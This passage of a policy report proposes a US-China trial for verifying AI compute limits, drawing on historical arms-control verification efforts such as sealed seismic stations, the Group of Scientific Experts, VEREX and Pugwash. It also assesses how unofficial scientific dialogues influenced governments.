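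Cobalt-60 was an easy substitute because it gives off two strong, distinctive gamma rays, whereas Fetter and colleagues had to recognize plutonium from many weaker ones. The exercise also left out the harder problem of checking whether the hosts had tampered with the equipment they supplied to the inspectors in the secure area. Britain and Norway could reasonably postpone that problem because they are allies, but Washington and Beijing would have to deal with it from the start.

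### The disarmament verification partnership

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification involved many more countries. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, launched it in 2014. More than 25 countries have taken part, some with nuclear weapons and some without. Its members divided the process of dismantling a warhead into 14 steps and considered how inspectors could monitor them.

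In 2019 France and Germany held an exercise at a research center in Jülich, Germany, in which one multinational team inspected the dismantling of an imaginary weapon and another played the hosts. In Belgium that year, other members tested radiation detectors on reactor fuel containing plutonium, which resembles warhead material more closely than cobalt does.

A partnership of this size lets countries without nuclear weapons gain experience with inspections they might one day have to trust. But nuclear powers cannot show real warheads to so many governments, so the exercises use substitutes. Russia and China sent observers in the early years but did not take part in the later work, so the partnership has tested procedures among countries that mostly trust each other. For AI, it is a better model for spreading a method than for testing whether the method works between rivals.

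### A first AI trial

The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing already include some of the equipment for an AI experiment. Lucid's test site also has a government-funded red team, which the Cold War experiments lacked. Amodo reports that this team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones.

According to nacicankaya, participants in the Berkeley workshop thought that small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts could come close to representing treaty equipment. For the taps, researchers could use programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or custom-programmed chips, which are more secure. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems had grown out of weaker ones, which also supports starting small.

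The design below is an illustration, and no government or company has adopted it. It tests both rechecking, which addresses the question in the specimen mandate, and the search for computing that an operator leaves out of its log.

| Part of the trial | Design |
|---|---|
| Place | A university in a third country that already has suitable chips |
| Equipment | 48 working chips, 16 checking chips, taps on every outgoing cable and a power meter |
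| Model | A model that anyone can download, and a slightly altered copy |
| Teams | An American team operates the chips while a Chinese team inspects. They swap halfway. Each government pays for a red team, and the university provides a referee. |
| Honest sessions | In 93 four-hour sessions, the operator logs 10,000 segments truthfully. |
| False logs | In another 93, the operator secretly runs the altered model in 50 segments. |
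| Undeclared work | In another 93, the operator logs everything else truthfully but uses eight chips for a secret job. |
| To pass | The inspectors raise at most one false alarm and miss at most one violation of each kind. |
| Reporting | Both teams receive all the test data and sign one report. |

The referee chooses the order of the sessions at random and tells only the operator. The inspectors don't learn the number of sessions of each kind or any of their scores until the end, so they can't adjust their guesses. At six sessions a day, the trial takes about seven weeks.

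The trial needs 93 sessions of each kind because a small number of successes proves little. Suppose a method really misses 5% of violations, the limit in the problem statement. The chance that it misses at most one in 93 sessions is

0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.05.

A method that bad would therefore pass only about one time in twenty. If the inspectors were allowed no mistakes, 59 sessions would be enough, but then a single faulty cable could ruin the trial.

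A good method also needs a reasonable chance of passing. The earlier rule of four failures in 1,300 rechecks barely met the 5% limits, so it would have less than a 1% chance of passing both the false-alarm and false-log tests. The inspectors could instead recheck 3,000 segments and raise an alarm at nine failures. If 0.1% of true segments fail, as in the earlier example, this rule gives a false alarm in about 0.4% of honest sessions and misses about 0.7% of false logs. It would pass both tests about 80% of the time.

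The checking chips could keep up with this. They have a third of the working chips' capacity, and 3,000 segments are 30% of the log, so rechecking would take about 3 hours and 36 minutes of each four-hour session. But the 0.1% failure rate is an assumption, so the teams should measure the real rate in a short pilot and then finalize the rule before the scored sessions begin.

The red teams would choose and disguise the undeclared jobs. Rechecking the log would not reveal these jobs, so the inspectors would look for them in the network traffic and power readings. A power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated would give at least one false alarm in about 38% of honest four-hour sessions, if its five-minute readings were independent. The inspectors would therefore have to combine the readings from a whole session and count the meter's false alarms toward the same limit.

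### Measuring leaks

The trial should also test whether the inspectors learn anything they should not. In each session, the referee could secretly give the operator one of two sets of customer requests, such as medical questions or legal ones. At the end, the inspectors would guess which set it was, using everything their equipment had shown them.

Inspectors guessing at random would be right in about 140 of the 279 sessions. They would be right in 154 or more only about 5% of the time, so the teams could agree in advance to treat 154 or more correct guesses as evidence of a leak. If the equipment leaked enough for the inspectors to guess right in 60% of sessions, they would reach that threshold about 95% of the time.

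A low score would not prove that the equipment was safe, as the Livermore scientists showed when they compared the Black Sea readings with known designs. A separate team should therefore get the inspectors' data, a library of power and traffic records from known computing jobs, and several months to see what else it can learn. It might learn which model the operator used or how efficiently the chips ran. The joint report should include its findings.

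After the scored sessions, the red teams should have a month to attack the equipment however they like, including opening it. If they find an attack that works every time, the method is not ready, however well it did in the earlier sessions. The researchers can then fix the weakness and repeat the trial. Before the trial, they should agree on how long to keep any such attack secret if data centers already use similar equipment.

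### What a small trial cannot show

A method that works on 48 chips may fail in a large data center. Suppose inspectors treated a site with 96,000 chips as 2,000 clusters like the one in the trial. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per four-hour session, they would get about eight false alarms each session. They would need a different rule for the whole site. They could not calculate that rule from the trial alone, because large models and mixed generations of chips may cause more honest failures.

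The trial would also reveal nothing about secret data centers, because both teams would know where the chips are, just as the Americans on the *Slava* knew where the warhead was. Governments would still need satellites, chip records and informants to find undeclared sites.

The red teams would be much weaker than a real adversary. In a month they might break a network tap, but they could not secretly alter a chip in the factory or recruit someone at the chipmaker. The percentages from the trial would apply only to the kinds of cheating the teams tried.

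The operator of an open model also has little to lose if someone copies it, so he may let inspectors open cabinets and attach sensors, which a company with a model worth billions of dollars would refuse. The university could test this by asking several AI companies to mark the steps in the inspectors' procedures that they would not allow. The teams could then repeat some sessions without those steps and count how many more violations they miss.

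Finally, if the university owned only Nvidia chips, the results would not show whether the method worked on Huawei's. Both governments would want to know that before relying on the method, so the second trial should use Chinese chips.

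## Carrying findings into official negotiations

A joint trial can show how well a method works, but only governments can accept a limit, pay for monitoring equipment or let inspectors in. The members should therefore agree before the first session on how their findings will reach officials, while nobody knows which government the results will please.

### From the test site to the ministry

Each government could send one or two observers from the start, preferably officials who would later help write instructions for negotiators. An official who has watched inspectors miss a false log will understand a 5% error rate better than one who has only read about it.

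The observers may make people less candid, though. At a Pugwash meeting in Cambridge, England, in August 1962, the physicist Freeman Dyson saw how official positions can take over a discussion. Dyson (1962) writes in *Pugwash 1962* that his working group talked freely because its subject, security in a disarmed world, was remote from the official talks in Geneva. The subject of another group, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, was close to those talks, and its members ended up defending their governments' positions. An AI group could let officials watch the trials but keep them out of the sessions where members criticize their own side's methods.

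The members then have to write a joint text, which can spoil a good discussion. Dyson's group talked for three days, but on the fourth the Soviet scientists asked for an agreed statement, which they promised to circulate at a high level in their government. The group spent the day arguing over wording. The physicist Leo Szilard said he would help by leaving, and did not come back. The group's statement covered only points to which nobody seriously objected.

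The Soviet scientists had a point, because officials who were not in the room need something to read. A group can avoid most of the haggling if it doesn't try to agree on everything. Its report could list the measurements, then the conclusions all members accept, then the disputed ones, with each side's explanation in its own words. For example, both teams might report that 0.1% of honest segments failed a recheck. The American members might expect the same rate on larger models and the Chinese members a higher one, and both might agree that a test on 1,000 chips would settle the question. That entry would be more useful to a negotiator than a vague sentence both sides could sign, which would hide the disagreement.

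The two co-chairs should present the report together in both capitals, ideally within a week, so that neither government suspects the other of hearing more. Each delegation can then brief its own officials alone. Those officials will want to ask questions they would not ask in front of foreigners, such as whether the other side's engineers seemed to be withholding information.

After the 1962 Pugwash meetings, Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, wrote a private report of this kind, *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963). In it, he records a Soviet general's remark that his country now had many mobile weapons, but warns that the general might not have known the facts and might have wanted the remark to reach American officials. Officials need to receive such warnings along with the remarks. But Brennan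 showed his notes to only a few colleagues in September 1962 and did not circulate them more widely until the following May. A mandate should set the date of the briefings so that officials do not wait eight months for useful observations.

The governments also have to decide whether to publish the findings. Outside experts can find mistakes in a published report, and officials in other countries can use it. Publication also makes it harder for a ministry to suppress an unwelcome result. But it can help those who want to cheat, and a government may resent a public finding that a limit it opposes is verifiable. A private report avoids both problems, but officials may ignore it.

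A group could publish its methods and error rates but withhold any attack that still works. The members could publish the day after the specimen mandate's 90-day deadline for a reply, leaving out any passages a government has specifically identified as secret.

If both governments like the findings, they can make the group official by appointing delegates and attaching it to a negotiating body. They can do this without starting negotiations. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) notes that governments often ask expert groups for recommendations without letting them negotiate. Participants in VERTIC's workshops also thought that states should be able to interpret such a group's mandate to suit their own policies. For example, Washington could join an AI group to reduce misuse, while Beijing could join to gain a say in technical standards.

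The governments should bring some of the dialogue's members into the official work, since they know why earlier methods failed, and leave others outside to criticize it. They also need to state whether the dialogue's findings can still be revised, because the 1958 test-ban experts left that unclear about their own findings.

### Sealed seismic stations

Pugwash scientists once got an idea to heads of government in about three months. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three American and three Soviet scientists at the London conference in September 1962 outlined a large system of automatic seismic stations. The stations would record ground movements in sealed "black boxes", which an international authority would periodically receive and check. The 1958 plan had called for at least 30 people at each control post, so the black boxes would have let the Soviet Union accept monitoring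 with far fewer foreigners on its soil.

By December 19, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev had suggested three locations for such stations in a letter to President Kennedy. He described the idea as a British proposal that the United States had accepted, but Kennedy had heard it was Soviet. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the American signatories did not represent the government and had not discussed the plan with responsible officials. None of them was a seismologist. He thought their agreement showed only that the idea deserved further study.

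Kennedy also objected to the locations, which were outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help detect underground events but would probably not help identify many of them as earthquakes, so they would do little to reduce the number of suspicious events that inspectors might need to visit. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and suggested that stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number on Soviet soil. He also wanted American or international observers to visit with portable seismometers to compare readings.

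Khrushchev agreed on January 7 to move two of the stations. American, British and Soviet officials met ten times that month, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. At one meeting, the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations and offered to send data from all or some of them to an international center. The American side described automatic stations it might accept in the United States, according to the department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

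The talks stalled over how many times a year inspectors could visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had hinted at two to four visits, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The United States eventually came down to seven and the Soviet Union would not go above three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Moscow had already proposed three in August 1960 and withdrawn the offer in November 1961, as Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* shows.

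Moscow hoped the boxes would break the impasse over inspections, whereas Washington saw them as a supplement to inspections and national monitoring, according to FAS. The scientists might have helped by calculating how many events would remain unidentified with three, ten or thirty stations, and therefore how many inspections each extra station could replace. But even that might not have worked, because a Soviet deputy minister rejected the scientific basis for the number of inspections altogether, as Dean recalls in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*.

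The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, so it needed no seismic stations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed stations again in talks from 1977 to 1980. The Soviet Union accepted in principle ten tamper-resistant stations on its territory, but the talks ended without a treaty.

The scientists had proposed a large system, but Khrushchev offered only three stations. An AI group could make such cuts easy to spot by stating the smallest version of a method that would still work. For example, if inspectors need 1,300 rechecks to meet the agreed limits, its report should explain what they would miss with 100.

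### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists had much more influence when governments gave them an official forum. Seismologists from several countries met at the disarmament conference in Geneva in July 1973. According to *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), the Swedish defense researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete, and they wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. Sweden formally proposed one in mid-1976 (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament 1976), and the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts on July 22.

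The group's task was to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system" for earthquakes and underground explosions. For political reasons, governments did not let it study other ways of detecting a nuclear test. The Soviet Union did not attend the first session that August but joined one or more of the next three. The group met for about four weeks a year, or some 80 weeks over 20 years, while hundreds of people in members' home countries built stations and analyzed data.

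In 1978 the group proposed a network of more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centers to process it. Telex lines then carried about 80 bits a second, so the scientists divided the data into two levels. Every station would routinely send a short summary of each signal, such as when it arrived and how strong it was. It would send the full recording only if someone asked about a particular event. At telex speed, sending the 3.1 megabytes that the system exchanged each day in 1991 would have taken more than three and a half days.

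The group ran three worldwide tests, mostly using natural earthquakes. This allowed countries to practice without waiting for anyone to explode a bomb.

| Test | What took part | What it tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries, with data centers in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | Exchanging and analyzing summaries |
| 1991 | A similar number of stations, and a fourth center in Canberra | Exchanging full recordings over faster links |
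| 1995 to 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Running one center near Washington as a prototype for a treaty |

The 1991 test led the group to replace its several data centers with a single one and divide the stations into two tiers. About 50 primary stations would send data continuously, and about 100 auxiliary stations would send it on request. These figures come mainly from Dahlman (2013), *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear*.

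Negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in 1994. The conference told its negotiators to take the group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organization. The group's third test was running while they wrote the treaty, which they finished in 1996. The treaty's seismic network followed the basic design of 1978, and Dahlman says the group's work also served as a template for the other monitoring technologies. The prototype center kept working until 2000, and its engineers finished transferring the software to the treaty organization in Vienna in early 2002.

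Dahlman attributes the success partly to continuity, since the group had only two chairmen in 20 years, both Swedish. Its link to the conference also made it easier for states to pay for stations and send experts. But Dahlman was one of those chairmen, Console was a member, and the group's scientific secretary co-wrote another history (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*). Insiders are likely to think well of their own project. The treaty organization's later use of the stations and software is better evidence of success.

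The group's first mandate ended with a report in 1978, its second with another in 1979, and its third ran until 1984. Governments could likewise give an AI group one year for its first question and a longer mandate if the answer proves useful. They probably cannot wait 18 years, however, because the chips and models would have changed many times by then.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Work on chemical weapons combined unofficial meetings with government-funded research. In 1974, Pugwash began a series of workshops on chemical warfare where scientists could discuss verification with diplomats attending in a private capacity. Finland, which had no chemical weapons, paid university chemists to develop ways of identifying poison gases and related chemicals in samples. The chemists published their first manual in 1977, and Finland gave their results to the conference in Geneva.

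Governments gave their negotiators a full mandate for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1984, ran trial inspections at chemical plants later in the decade, and completed the convention in 1992. It took effect in 1997. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the convention now has 193 members, and its inspectors can make routine visits or investigate a suspected violation.

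It is hard to say how much the unofficial work contributed to the negotiations. Some of the same people attended both the workshops and the official talks, so ideas passed between them without leaving much of a record. Moscow also accepted intrusive inspections in the late 1980s, which removed an obstacle beyond the chemists' control. The Finnish manuals are easier to assess, because a laboratory could follow their procedures and see whether they worked.

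An official expert group on biological weapons had no such success. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors exposed the program. In 1991 the convention's members created a group of governmental experts, known as VEREX, to examine verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. In 1992 and 1993 the experts assessed 21 measures, including declarations, satellite observation, inspections and the testing of samples. They concluded that some could increase confidence in compliance, especially in combination.

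Governments began negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues also cite the concern about proprietary information.

The biological problem was harder than the seismic one. The same equipment can grow microbes for a vaccine or a weapon, and a small quantity is enough to start a new batch. But VEREX's experts could also call a measure useful without saying how much cheating it would miss or how much a drug company would have to reveal. Members could therefore accept the report and still disagree about whether any protocol was worth having. Trials in commercial laboratories that recorded error rates and what each inspector learned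 would have given them better information. Such trials might not have persuaded Washington, which had doubted before VEREX met that anyone could verify the convention.

| Route | First technical work | Use in official talks | Time between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash proposal for sealed stations | September 1962 | December 1962 | 3 months | The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests |
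| Group of Scientific Experts | 1976 | 1994 | 18 years | Monitoring system in the 1996 treaty |
| Pugwash workshops and Finnish research on chemical weapons | 1974 | 1984, under a full negotiating mandate | 10 years | Convention completed in 1992 |
| VEREX | 1992 | 1995 | 3 years | Talks collapsed in 2001 |

The two quickest routes produced no verification system. Four cases are too few to show that slow work is better, but they show that negotiators' attention is a poor measure of success. Negotiators took up the sealed stations before anyone had tested them, whereas the Group of Scientific Experts had run its system twice before the 1994 talks began.

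### Who could receive findings on AI

An AI group could report to at least three official bodies, but none has a mandate to negotiate a verification system.

The US-China dialogue is the most direct route. The officials involved can take a finding to their leaders, but neither government has named an office to receive technical reports.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose filling this gap with a coordinating group with several subgroups that would include technical officials and industry representatives. The group would develop shared definitions, exchange information, set up incident-reporting procedures and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such channels can last if meetings are regular, the scope is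 narrow and both sides gain practical benefits.

Verification would help with the last of their four functions, though it is not one of the four itself. If an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, investigators would want to know which model had been running and whether anyone had altered the logs. A subgroup on incidents could therefore use a method for checking logs well before the two countries agreed to any limits.

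The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader audience and less power. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses existing research in an annual report, which the dialogue discusses. It covers only nonmilitary AI, and its reports are not supposed to prescribe policy. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the dialogue does not negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Neither body is therefore likely to pay for a trial.

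The panel reviews existing research, so an AI group that wants the panel's attention should publish. The panel could then compare the group's results with other work and explain them to countries that took no part in the trial. Camelli and de Mooij want the panel to help develop their proposed framework for testing advanced models, and a method that answers the question in the specimen mandate would fit well in that framework.

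The network of national AI institutes has the most relevant technical staff. Governments set up these institutes to measure the risks of advanced AI and share research on testing it. Nine countries and the European Union launched the network in 2024, and in late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but they have no authority to inspect one another's data centers.

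China was not a founding member, so if only the institutes repeated a trial, Beijing could dismiss the result as the work of America's partners. A Chinese laboratory should therefore receive the same equipment, software and test plan when the institutes do.

| Recipient | Current mandate | Best use of the findings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Decide whether to fund more trials or start an official expert group | No named technical office |
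| UN scientific panel | Assess published research on nonmilitary AI | Review the evidence and explain it to other countries | Cannot run trials or negotiate |
| Network of AI institutes | Develop and compare ways of measuring and testing AI | Repeat the experiments | China was not a founding member |

The group should report to the two governments first, because they commissioned the work and would have to accept any inspections. It could send the public version to the panel and the institutes as soon as the 90-day reply period ends, so the findings would still have readers if the US-China dialogue had lapsed by then.

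### Technical agreement without political will

A skeptic could argue from these cases that technical agreement is worthless until governments want a treaty. Sealed stations did not save the test-ban talks in 1963, nor did VEREX save the biological protocol. Politics also delayed the 1996 treaty. According to the Acronym Institute, France wanted to keep the option of testing until it elected a president in May 1995, and China wanted to finish more tests. The treaty has still not entered into force. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) discusses how governments could bring it into force.

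The Group of Scientific Experts began work when, as VERTIC puts it, there was "little or no political appetite" for a test ban. The skeptic is right that no measurement can make a government accept limits it does not want, but when governments changed their minds, they negotiated the treaty in less than three years. Designing and testing the monitoring system had taken much longer. If the experts had waited for political will, the diplomats would have had to choose between an untested system and a long delay.

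The delay could have been harmful, because political will can also disappear. The US Senate refused to approve the treaty in 1999. Nobody can know whether a later negotiation would have succeeded, but a government that spends the few years when it has political support for an agreement developing sensors may have no time left to agree on how to use them.

Baker recommends preparing for such a moment by building a limited verification system for AI, with legal authority and working precedents that governments can extend quickly. Two countries might begin by letting each other's experts monitor a few university clusters. If a serious accident later persuaded leaders to limit AI training, trained inspectors, tested equipment and a legal arrangement for visits would already be in place.

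Preparation has its own political risk, because ministers can look busy by telling critics that experts are examining the problem and then extending the study each year. The specimen mandate makes this harder by expiring after the governments reply. The final report should also list the decisions that only governments can make, such as how many missed violations to tolerate, so that they cannot blame the researchers for leaving those decisions open.

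Technical agreement also goes out of date. The Group of Scientific Experts kept its basic design from 1978 but had to replace the telex lines, the data formats and the arrangement of data centers. Dahlman warns that a monitoring system can become obsolete if a treaty fixes its details. An AI group whose governments are not ready to negotiate could repeat its trial each year on current chips and models, which would cost much less than starting again. The group should stop the trials if the methods no longer improve and neither government can name a decision that another trial would help it make.

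## Judging whether a dialogue has worked

A sponsor deciding whether to pay for another year of meetings will want to know whether the meetings changed what officials did. Participants are poor judges of this. British Pugwash (2025) writes that the Pugwash conferences "have been widely credited with laying the foundations" for treaties that include the 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention. Yet the test ban made no use of the sealed seismic stations that Pugwash scientists proposed, and the biological convention has no inspectors. Von Hippel and colleagues, who took part in the seismic and warhead experiments of the 1980s, also credit scientists with helping to end the nuclear arms race.

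Officials seldom have a reason to share credit, and they may not know where an idea came from, as Khrushchev's and Kennedy's different accounts of the sealed stations showed. The deniability that Edelman values in unofficial talks also leaves historians with little evidence.

A treaty that follows meetings between scientists is weak evidence that the meetings helped. Governments that already want better relations are more willing to let their scientists meet, so meetings and treaties would tend to occur together even if the meetings achieved nothing.

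### Scientists and the missile defense treaty

The political scientist Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), used Russian archives and interviews to study how foreign scientists and doctors affected Soviet policy from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. Many people believed that such groups had hardly mattered and that President Reagan's military buildup had ended the Cold War. Abrams (2001), in a review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, praises Evangelista for comparing the scientists' influence with other explanations. Abrams had helped found the international physicians' group whose work the book also covers, so he was hardly neutral.

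One of Evangelista's main cases is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles. American scientists had concluded in the 1960s that such defenses were dangerous. A country facing them would build more missiles to overwhelm them. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defenses could cope better with the enemy's surviving missiles. The argument was unfamiliar in the Soviet Union, where the armed forces still planned to strike first if they saw an attack coming. The Americans made their case at Pugwash conferences and in smaller meetings that grew out of them.

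In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* (2022), Rani broke the case into six claims and judged the evidence for each, relying mainly on Evangelista's research.

| Claim | Rani's verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Participants invent new policies | No positive evidence | The Americans had developed their argument at home. |
| Participants change their minds | Strong | The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply skeptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. |
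| They would not have done so otherwise | Weak | Soviet scientists had few other chances to question Americans, but some Soviet citizens turned against missile defense without attending Pugwash. |
| Participants influence their government | Weak | They had access to Soviet leaders, but there is very little evidence that they appealed to them directly. |
| The two sides share information and build trust | None for information, strong for trust | The governments did not use Pugwash to reveal their plans, but the scientists formed close relationships. |
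| The resulting policy helps both sides | Weak | The treaty improved relations but probably did little directly to slow the arms race. |

Even the strong evidence that minds changed comes mostly from one man's case, as described by two Americans who met him before and after. Rani infers that other Soviet scientists probably changed their minds too, which is plausible but unproven.

It is harder to show that the scientists then persuaded their leaders. The Soviet government used the American argument in public and in private messages to Washington, and Evangelista takes this as a sign that someone had explained it to the leadership. But Soviet leaders may simply have been using terms that Americans would accept. They also wanted an arms control agreement of some kind, and their own missile defenses were not working well.

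Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have already given up on missile defense, in which case they would have signed the treaty without the scientists. Or they may still have had hopes for it, in which case the scientists' warnings mattered a great deal. Even then, the leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials before and during the treaty talks. If one arbitrarily assumes an even chance that the scientists, rather than the officials, persuaded the leaders in the second case, the probability that the scientists made the difference is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

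Rani nevertheless calls the case a big win and a proof of concept, and a commenter on the study objected that this was hard to square with the even odds. The objection seems right. Even a one-in-four chance of having made the decisive difference to a major treaty would make a few dozen meetings well worth holding, but it does not prove that the meetings worked.

Archival records are also biased. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Evangelista describes a September 1972 report as particularly valuable. In that report, Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, tried to justify continued government support. He was writing four months after the missile treaty and had a strong reason to make the group look influential.

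### Expert communities and the route to government

In 1992 the political scientist Emanuel Adler studied the same treaty from the American side. He focused on an epistemic community, a network of specialists whose recognized expertise gives them authority on a policy question. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories about how one might start. Adler traced how American politicians adopted their experts' theories as assumptions, and how those theories spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty.

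His work is most convincing on where the ideas came from, and Rani's finding that the Americans came to Pugwash with their argument already worked out fits it well. But an idea can appear in a treaty without being the reason leaders signed. A historian of arms control, commenting on Rani's study, also pointed to newer research arguing that many American nuclear policymakers never accepted a balance of mutual destruction and kept looking for an advantage. If that is correct, the experts had persuaded fewer people in Washington than the treaty implies.

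Some scholars are much more confident than Rani. HSFK, a German peace research institute, credits Pugwash and a related study group led by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty with helping to radically change Moscow's position on missile defense. Rani's weaker verdict seems closer to what the surviving evidence supports.

In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who has organized many unofficial talks, looks closely at the more practical problem of what practitioners call transfer, the passing of ideas from a meeting to a government. Guest and Williams take their definition of Track II from this book, which draws on dialogues in several regions. Its most useful lesson for a sponsor is that organizers need to plan for transfer, for example by inviting people whom officials will listen to. However, a practitioner's examples can show how transfer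 happens without showing how often it does.

Studies of Pugwash have a similar limitation, because scholars tend to choose it for its fame. The historian who commented on Rani's study also warned about this. Rani replied that the aim was to learn the most a dialogue could achieve, since a few large successes may account for most of the value of all such talks. This reasoning suits a foundation that can fund twenty dialogues and wait for one to succeed, but a ministry with a single verification group needs a way to tell whether that group is doing any good.

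### Propaganda

In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a critical analysis of Pugwash. The harshest American critics of Pugwash called it a Communist front, while Soviet hardliners thought it served Western imperialism.

The American critics were right that the Soviet government hoped, in the early years, to use Pugwash to promote its foreign policy. It chose who could attend and watched what they said. China also kept political control of its delegation. According to Evangelista and colleagues, the U.S. State Department imposed limits too. In the early 1960s it forbade scientists who advised the government's arms control agency to hold separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices.

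But the Soviet government did not fully control the outcome, or even its own delegation by the time missile defense came up. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defenses and a Soviet military official argued against it. A government staging propaganda would have wanted them to agree. The dispute also drew Soviet leaders' attention, so it may have spread the American argument more than a polite consensus would have.

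A sponsor of AI talks can look for disagreements within each delegation. If six experts from one country never disagree with each other on a technical question in a year of talks, they are probably following instructions.

### Espionage

Intelligence services took an interest in these meetings. Evangelista identifies one Soviet Pugwash participant as a KGB agent and suggests that he could have reported the discussions directly to the top leadership. Such reporting would have been intelligence gathering, but it would also have carried the scientists' argument to the leaders they hoped to reach.

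There is much less evidence that dialogue leaked important secrets. Nobody has shown that the joint workshops of American and Chinese nuclear laboratories leaked any, although accusations that they had were enough to end them. Guest and Williams write that a government that learns how advanced its rival's AI systems are may become less uncertain about the risks of confrontation and act more boldly. This effect would be difficult to detect afterwards. They also report that American policymakers complain that Washington has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. A sponsor should record any such concession as a drawback of the talks.

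### Talking instead of deciding

Critics also say that governments use talks to avoid decisions. Khrushchev expected this from the 1958 test-ban conference, but Eisenhower announced a pause in American tests as soon as it ended. The Group of Scientific Experts is a less clear case. It met for 18 years before treaty negotiations began, and a government that wanted to keep testing could have cited its work as a sign of good faith. But nobody can know what treaty, if any, governments would have negotiated without it.

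The missile defense treaty suggests a less obvious kind of substitution, in which governments limit something that neither was about to build. Rani argues that by 1972 Soviet leaders were fairly pessimistic about missile defense, and Washington had no plans for a system that could stop a full-scale Soviet attack. Meanwhile, the Soviet stockpile of nuclear warheads kept growing quickly. The treaty still had value as part of the two countries' first bilateral arms control agreement, and it made later negotiations easier. An AI dialogue could similarly lead to a well-verified limit on a practice that companies had already abandoned. A sponsor should ask which planned projects an agreement stopped before judging it a success.

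### Misleading the other side

Judging by the record, the strongest criticism of such talks is that they can mislead people about a rival's intentions. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a germ-weapons laboratory, which would have meant that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1988 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their explanation in the United States. The doctors blamed infected meat, and Meselson found this plausible.

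The Soviet explanation was false. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk that mapped where the victims had been and compared the pattern with wind records. In 1994 the team concluded that the spores had come from a military facility. Its evidence from the site disproved a story that personal trust had helped make respectable.

A subtler risk in the strategic talks was that an American who persuaded a Soviet scientist that deterrence required vulnerability might assume Soviet generals agreed, although the armed forces had their own plans. Rani thinks the two governments' use of the same language made agreement easier even if the Soviet side was partly pretending. That may be true, but a government that mistakes pretense for a change of policy could give up a defense it needs.

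AI researchers could be misled in the same ways. A Chinese or American engineer may sincerely say that their country has no interest in evading a training limit, but neither can know what every agency at home intends. Their sponsors should give much more weight to what the group has measured than to impressions of the other side's goodwill.

### The 2024 nuclear statement

The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is the best candidate for a success of unofficial AI talks. By then, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been meeting for five years. It covered closely related questions, and its members included former officials who could reach their governments, so it may have influenced the statement.

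However, there is no evidence that the dialogue produced the statement. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua center calls the statement an important consensus but credits it to the presidents rather than the dialogue. In Brookings' 2026 interview about seven years of the talks, Edelman and Hass do not credit the dialogue either. Edelman says only that unofficial talks can hope to contribute better ideas than governments would otherwise have. People who are usually tempted to exaggerate their influence have not done so here. They may be protecting a confidence, but their silence is not evidence that the dialogue worked.

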